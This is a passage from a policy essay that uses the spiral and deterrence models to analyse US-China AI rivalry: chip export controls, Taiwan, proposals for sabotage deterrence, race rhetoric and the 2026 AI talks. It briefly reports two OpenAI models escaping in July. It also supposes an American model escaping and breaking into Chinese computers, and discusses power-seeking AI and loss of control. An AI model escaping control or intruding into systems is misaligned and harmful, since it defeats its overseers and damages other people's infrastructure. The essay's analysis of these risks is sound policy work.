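Both models treat a state as one decision-maker with a motive, but companies make many of the important decisions about AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* observes that the party-state pressures and limits Chinese companies but does not fully control them. Although Alibaba's 2025 announcement that it was pursuing superintelligence sounded like a national challenge to the United States, Sheehan told NBC News, in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), that "in reality, they're selling cloud services."

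Commercial motives influence American policy too. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while Scale AI and other companies benefit when Washington fears China. An analyst who read the H200 decision as reassurance, or the companies' warnings as the government's view, would misjudge American intentions. American analysts misread Soviet missile factories in a similar way.

Domestic politics can even determine when a rule comes out. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He had briefly stepped down after reports of, among other things, a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. The United States had worried about chips reaching China long before the scandal, but no Chinese action explains why the rule came out that week.

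Taiwan fits badly for a different reason. As Glaser argued, the two governments disagree about what the status quo there should be, so neither can prove itself a security seeker by promising to respect it. AI raises the stakes because factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. This would be true even if the two countries had no other quarrel about AI.

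### What would change the judgment?

On present evidence, the spiral model explains the dispute over chips better than the deterrence model does. Each government describes its own measures as protective and the other's as a bid for supremacy, and there is little public evidence that Beijing is trying to win a race to superintelligence. The deterrence model is a better guide to Taiwan, where China wants a change that the United States opposes. Both judgments are tentative, because a security-seeking state and an expansionist one would probably have said and done most of what China has. The observations below would better distinguish the two.

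| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| China lets foreigners inspect its largest data centers | A security seeker, since a state planning a secret breakthrough would lose too much |
| China gathers its scarce chips into one secret military project | A bid for a decisive lead, or fear of an American one |
| Washington loosens controls without trying to gain sales, and Beijing gives up something valuable in return | The spiral model fits the chip dispute |
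| Beijing responds to looser controls with wider demands, or with more pressure on Taiwan | The deterrence model fits |
| Washington offers to accept the same limits on its largest models that it wants China to accept | The United States would settle for security without dominance |

Inspection would be the most convincing of these and among the hardest to arrange. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more closely the two sides had to work together and the more trust they needed, because each risked exposing sensitive information. Inspections of data centers would be meant to build trust, but they would require a great deal of it from the start because the data centers hold commercial and military secrets.

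## How would each model have governments describe the AI competition?

American officials have to tell voters, allies, companies and Beijing what the AI competition is about without waiting for archives or inspections. Beijing will treat what they say as evidence of American aims. The two models lead to opposite advice about wording, as they do about arms.

### What the deterrence model recommends

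If China fits the deterrence model, as an expansionist state that takes restraint for weakness, Washington should say so and name the aims it attributes to Beijing. Allies and companies are unlikely to bear the cost of chip controls for a vague reason. Washington should also show that it will make sacrifices to stay ahead, and say in advance what it would do if China attacked Taiwan. Such language carries little risk under this model, which assumes that the adversary already knows the United States is no threat to it.

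Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 plan to get well ahead and then negotiate is the best-known case for making a lead in AI the priority. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He also argued, as Rendall and colleagues describe it, that a country comfortably ahead could use part of its lead to make its systems safe without letting a rival overtake it.

A country that is two months ahead can't pause for six months without losing its lead, so the argument depends on how long leads last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A small gap on a test can hide a larger one on harder tasks, and a shortage of chips could slow China later. But if leads usually last only months, the leading country has little time to pause.

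The leading country would also have to slow down just when doing so gave its rival the best chance to catch up. A president who had told the public that losing to China would be a catastrophe would find that hard. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States too, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether humans would control superintelligence.

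### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI published a different proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Two months earlier Wang had told Trump that America must win the AI war, but he and his coauthors now warned against trying to win a monopoly. They reasoned that a state that saw its rival getting close to superintelligence would sabotage the project before it could succeed. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and end by attacking data centers. If each government knew that the other could do this, neither would try to pull far ahead. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

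This proposal uses deterrence theory but does not depend on the deterrence model being correct. The threat could work even if both governments wanted only security, since each would still fear the other's superintelligence. The proposal also calls for different language, with Washington warning against any country's bid for superintelligence and having to accept that the warning applies to American companies.

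The first difficulty is knowing when to act, since a data center training a dangerous system may look like one serving customers. Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a large program. Bombing might stop one, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless. They think a government might take the risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. The United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

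Sabotage is a weak deterrent when the prize is large. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and its project costs 10. If sabotage would destroy only the project, the government should go ahead unless it thinks the sabotage is more than 90 percent likely to succeed. If the saboteur would also inflict harm worth 100, a 45 percent chance of success would be enough to deter the government, but harm on that scale would probably mean war.

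A frightened government might also respond to the threat by burying its data centers and hiding its best models. Its rival would then have good reason to suspect a secret bid for superintelligence, and a policy meant to keep both sides from racing could start a spiral.

### What the spiral model recommends

If China mainly wants security, American talk of winning adds to its fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing for superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. On that view, Washington should stop calling the competition a race, distinguish what it is protecting from what Beijing might suspect it wants, and offer reassurances that Beijing can verify.

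The wordings below are invented to show the difference.

| Subject | Under the deterrence model | Under the spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | "We will win the AI race." | "We will protect ourselves, and we do not need to dominate anyone to do it." |
| Chip controls | "China must not catch up." | "We are restricting military uses, and will relax the rule where we can verify civilian ones." |
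| Taiwan | "An attack would fail and would cost China dearly." | "We oppose a change to the status quo by either side." |
| Loss of control | "The world is safe only if America gets there first." | "An accident in either country could harm both." |

The two statements on Taiwan are compatible, and each makes the other more useful. A threat gives China a reason to hold back only if China believes that doing so will spare it the punishment. The two statements on chips conflict, because a government that wants to keep China behind in general can't honestly promise to relax the rule for civilian uses.

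An expansionist government could say everything in the right-hand column, so actions need to back up the statements. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on AI safety, which they think would signal cooperative intentions. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would be a weak signal, though, because even an expansionist state doesn't want its rival to lose control of a dangerous technology and would share the research too. The better reason to share it is that accidents would become less likely.

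Limits on the most advanced models would be more convincing, provided each side could verify them and would accept the monitoring. Even then, better algorithms might eventually let someone build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which inspectors would have trouble finding. Other writers recommend developing the kinds of AI that help defenders most. That would mean deliberately changing the offense-defense balance, and Rendall and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this can be done. For example, a program that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair the flaws or to exploit them.

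### Does calling it a race make it one?

Calling the AI competition a race could make it one, either by frightening the rival or by persuading a government to drop its own safeguards. Abiri concentrates on the safeguards, and uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to beat its rivals. In Paris in February 2025, for example, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their militaries and surveillance. The next month OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters of the ban said the country would otherwise lose to China. If each country reasons this way, both give up protection and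 neither gains a lasting lead.

Abiri argues that cutting rules to gain a lead in AI is a bad trade even for someone who cares only about national security. The lead soon disappears, while weaker oversight leaves the country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to biological weapons later and eventually to AI that nobody can control. Abiri also argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. The support for that claim is weaker, because much of the research concerns environmental regulation, where a delay of a few months rarely matters as much as it could in AI.

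The article shows that politicians and companies used the race as an argument against regulation. It is harder to show that the argument changed what governments did. Companies had reasons to want lighter rules whatever China was doing, and Congress did not enact the ban. China has been adding safety rules and planning an AI law despite years of American race talk. The evidence that race language weakens safeguards is stronger for the United States than for China.

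American rhetoric about the AI competition has not visibly drawn China into a race to superintelligence. That could mean that rhetoric has little effect, that it works slowly, or that China lacks the chips. The rhetoric also coincided with export controls, so nobody can separate their effects. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles did help persuade Kennedy to build more American ones, but Americans could not easily check those boasts. A Chinese official can read the American export rules, and probably learns more from them than from a slogan.

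The closest experimental evidence comes from surveys that Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran in both countries, though these tested perspective-taking and not race language. Imagining the rival's view often made people favor escalation, which is a reason to doubt that gentler wording would calm a public that already thinks the other side is hostile. A direct test would describe the same chip rule to Americans and Chinese, telling some that it is a way to win a race and others that it protects against attack, and compare what each group wanted its government to do next.

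### What softer language could hide

A supporter of the deterrence model would reply that governments soon stop preparing for a threat if they no longer name it. Export controls cost American companies money. If officials described China as a partner with a few differences, Nvidia would have a better case for selling to it, and Congress would have less reason to pay for enforcement. An expansionist China would welcome the new language and use similar language itself, because it could do so without giving anything up.

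Cooperative language also suits a country that is behind, because limits on AI would slow the leader most, or at least stop it from getting further ahead. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted them at the White House in September 2026. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same contrast in Shenzhen two months later. Each leader took the position we would expect from his country's place in the competition, so Xi's words are weak evidence that China wants only security, and Trump's are weak evidence that the United States wants to dominate.

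These objections work better against softer policies than against softer wording. Washington can enforce a chip rule strictly and still describe it narrowly, and a prosecutor can convict someone of stealing trade secrets without proving anything about Xi's ambitions. Narrow language may even deter better, because if American officials call everything part of one race, Beijing can't tell which acts the United States would fight over.

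The remaining danger is that officials will come to believe their own diplomatic language. Neville Chamberlain sincerely trusted Hitler. A government that is conciliatory in public therefore has a greater need for intelligence analysts who are free to say in private that the rival is cheating.

### A danger from the technology itself

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three risks. The first is that the United States could lose. The second is that the race could lead to war, because it would speed up automated weapons, leave both sides unsure of the balance of power and make each afraid of being overtaken. A government that was losing ground might hand the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. The third is that people would lose control of AI altogether, in which case neither country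 would have won.

They expect a race to make loss of control more likely because building a powerful system is faster and easier than building a safe one. Companies and governments in a hurry would put less time and money into safety. Secrecy would keep outsiders from noticing problems, and rivalry would keep American and Chinese researchers from working on them together. The least careful developer could then decide the outcome for everyone. The size of the danger is disputed. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of the AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

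Whether to race then depends on how much worse a government considers losing control than losing to its rival. Suppose racing raises its chance of finishing first from 40 to 60 percent, but also raises the chance that whoever finishes first loses control from 5 to 20 percent. Victory scores 100 and defeat scores 0. If losing control also scores 0, racing is better, by 48 to 38. If losing control scores below about −67, going carefully is better.

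The slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" implies that nothing is worse than coming second. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that it could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

Neither of Jervis's models accounts for the danger that a government could lose control of its own AI system. In both, harm comes from a rival government's decisions, but an AI program could harm the country that built it even if the rival never responded. Trust would not be enough to prevent this, since two friendly governments could each build a system that escaped. Each would need to know whether the other was competent as well as peaceful. Deterrence would not be enough either, because threats cannot prevent an accident that a government is already trying to avoid.

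A danger to both countries could unite them or give each a new reason to hurry. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's game can show when each would happen. In the earlier example, a state gained 0.8 from exploiting a restrained rival and lost 1 from being exploited. With those payoffs, a peaceful state would restrain itself only if the chance that its rival was hostile was at most one in six.

Suppose each country that races creates a danger of losing control that lowers both countries' payoffs by 0.4. Racing becomes less attractive, and a peaceful state can now accept up to a one-in-two chance that its rival is hostile. But suppose each government thinks only its rival would be careless. It then expects to lose 0.4 if its rival races alone, but only half as much if it joins the race, because it might finish first. The highest chance it can accept falls to one in seven.

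The phrase "shared threat" encourages restraint if both governments take it to mean that racing itself is dangerous, but it encourages haste if each takes it to mean that the other's AI is dangerous. The Chinese commentary that blamed American carelessness for the escape of two OpenAI models in July fits the second interpretation. So does Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark in November that an American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using for cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

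### The talks of 2026

The two governments used both kinds of language that autumn. Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meetings as the first dialogue on AI, held as part of the regular trade negotiations.

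During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American announcement calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one calls it an "AI Dialogue"; both appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). However, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term.

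The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all kinds of AI, so a Chinese analyst could misread an ordinary American plan to lead in AI as a plan to build AI far more capable than people.

The spiral model supports measures such as an incident channel. If an American AI model escaped and broke into Chinese computers, Washington could tell Beijing that the intrusion was not an attack. But an attacking government could say the same thing, so the warning would need evidence. Reporting an accident would also reveal what a country's AI models could do and how badly it guarded them, which gives each side a reason to delay reporting.

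The details matter for that reason, but the governments left most of them for later. A Chinese official involved in the talks told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short and that the November round would take up specific questions. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?") proposes that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents a country must report, how quickly it must report them, and what happens if it does not. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

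Chinese officials mostly spoke of shared responsibility. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should discuss rules that could apply worldwide and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent used both kinds of language. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

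Six days later Washington tightened its chip controls, and three days after that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China had threatened countermeasures but did not cancel the meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. That is a narrow basis for trust, because either country could have a different leader within a few years.

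The main result on AI was an understanding between Trump and Xi that people should stay involved in military decisions that use it. Bessent, who gave the public account, told CNBC that it covered any military decision, then said in the same interview that it covered only major operations, which would leave out most uses of a drone. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Inspectors could not easily check compliance, since the same weapon can often run with or without a person approving its targets. The understanding may still be useful if each military already wanted the rule and feared only that the other would drop it.

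It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place, or whether officials counted the Shenzhen meeting as that round. On 24 November the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the round as scheduled for that month. In the accompanying article, Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. No agreed list of reportable incidents was public by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

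Supporters of either model can find some support in this record. The chip controls did not stop China from talking, which suggests that firmness and dialogue can coexist. But China also wanted to keep a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, so it had other reasons to attend. The talks did not cover chips, the subject on which each side most suspects the other, so they could have gone well without making either government feel much safer.

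### Combining firmness and reassurance

Most serious proposals mix the two models but differ in what they would offer China and when. Bessent would cooperate on accidents and military control while competing on everything else. Aschenbrenner would compete first and bargain later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would have each side keep the other's projects under threat, and would also strengthen American industry and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Rendall and colleagues would begin with safety research and share the results, even if China offered nothing in return.

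The approaches differ in what a China that wanted only security could do to become safer. Under Bessent's, it could report accidents promptly, but he has not said what conduct would lead Washington to loosen the chip controls. Under Aschenbrenner's, it could accept American terms and hope that the United States used its power well. Mutual sabotage offers more, because China would be left alone if it could prove that it was not trying to gain a decisive lead. Shared research would make an accident less likely but would not protect China from an American monopoly.

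Sharing safety research would do little to restrain an expansionist China, and might help it if the research also made Chinese models more capable. Bessent's and Aschenbrenner's approaches would both deny China the best chips for a time. Sabotage might stop China, at some risk of war.

If Washington is unsure whether China is expansionist or frightened, it could keep strict controls on the chips most useful for an attack and publish the conditions under which it would relax them. It could also ask for inspection of China's largest data centers and offer to open its own. An expansionist China would probably refuse, but Washington would still have its controls. A frightened China might also refuse, at least at first, so one refusal would not prove that China is expansionist.
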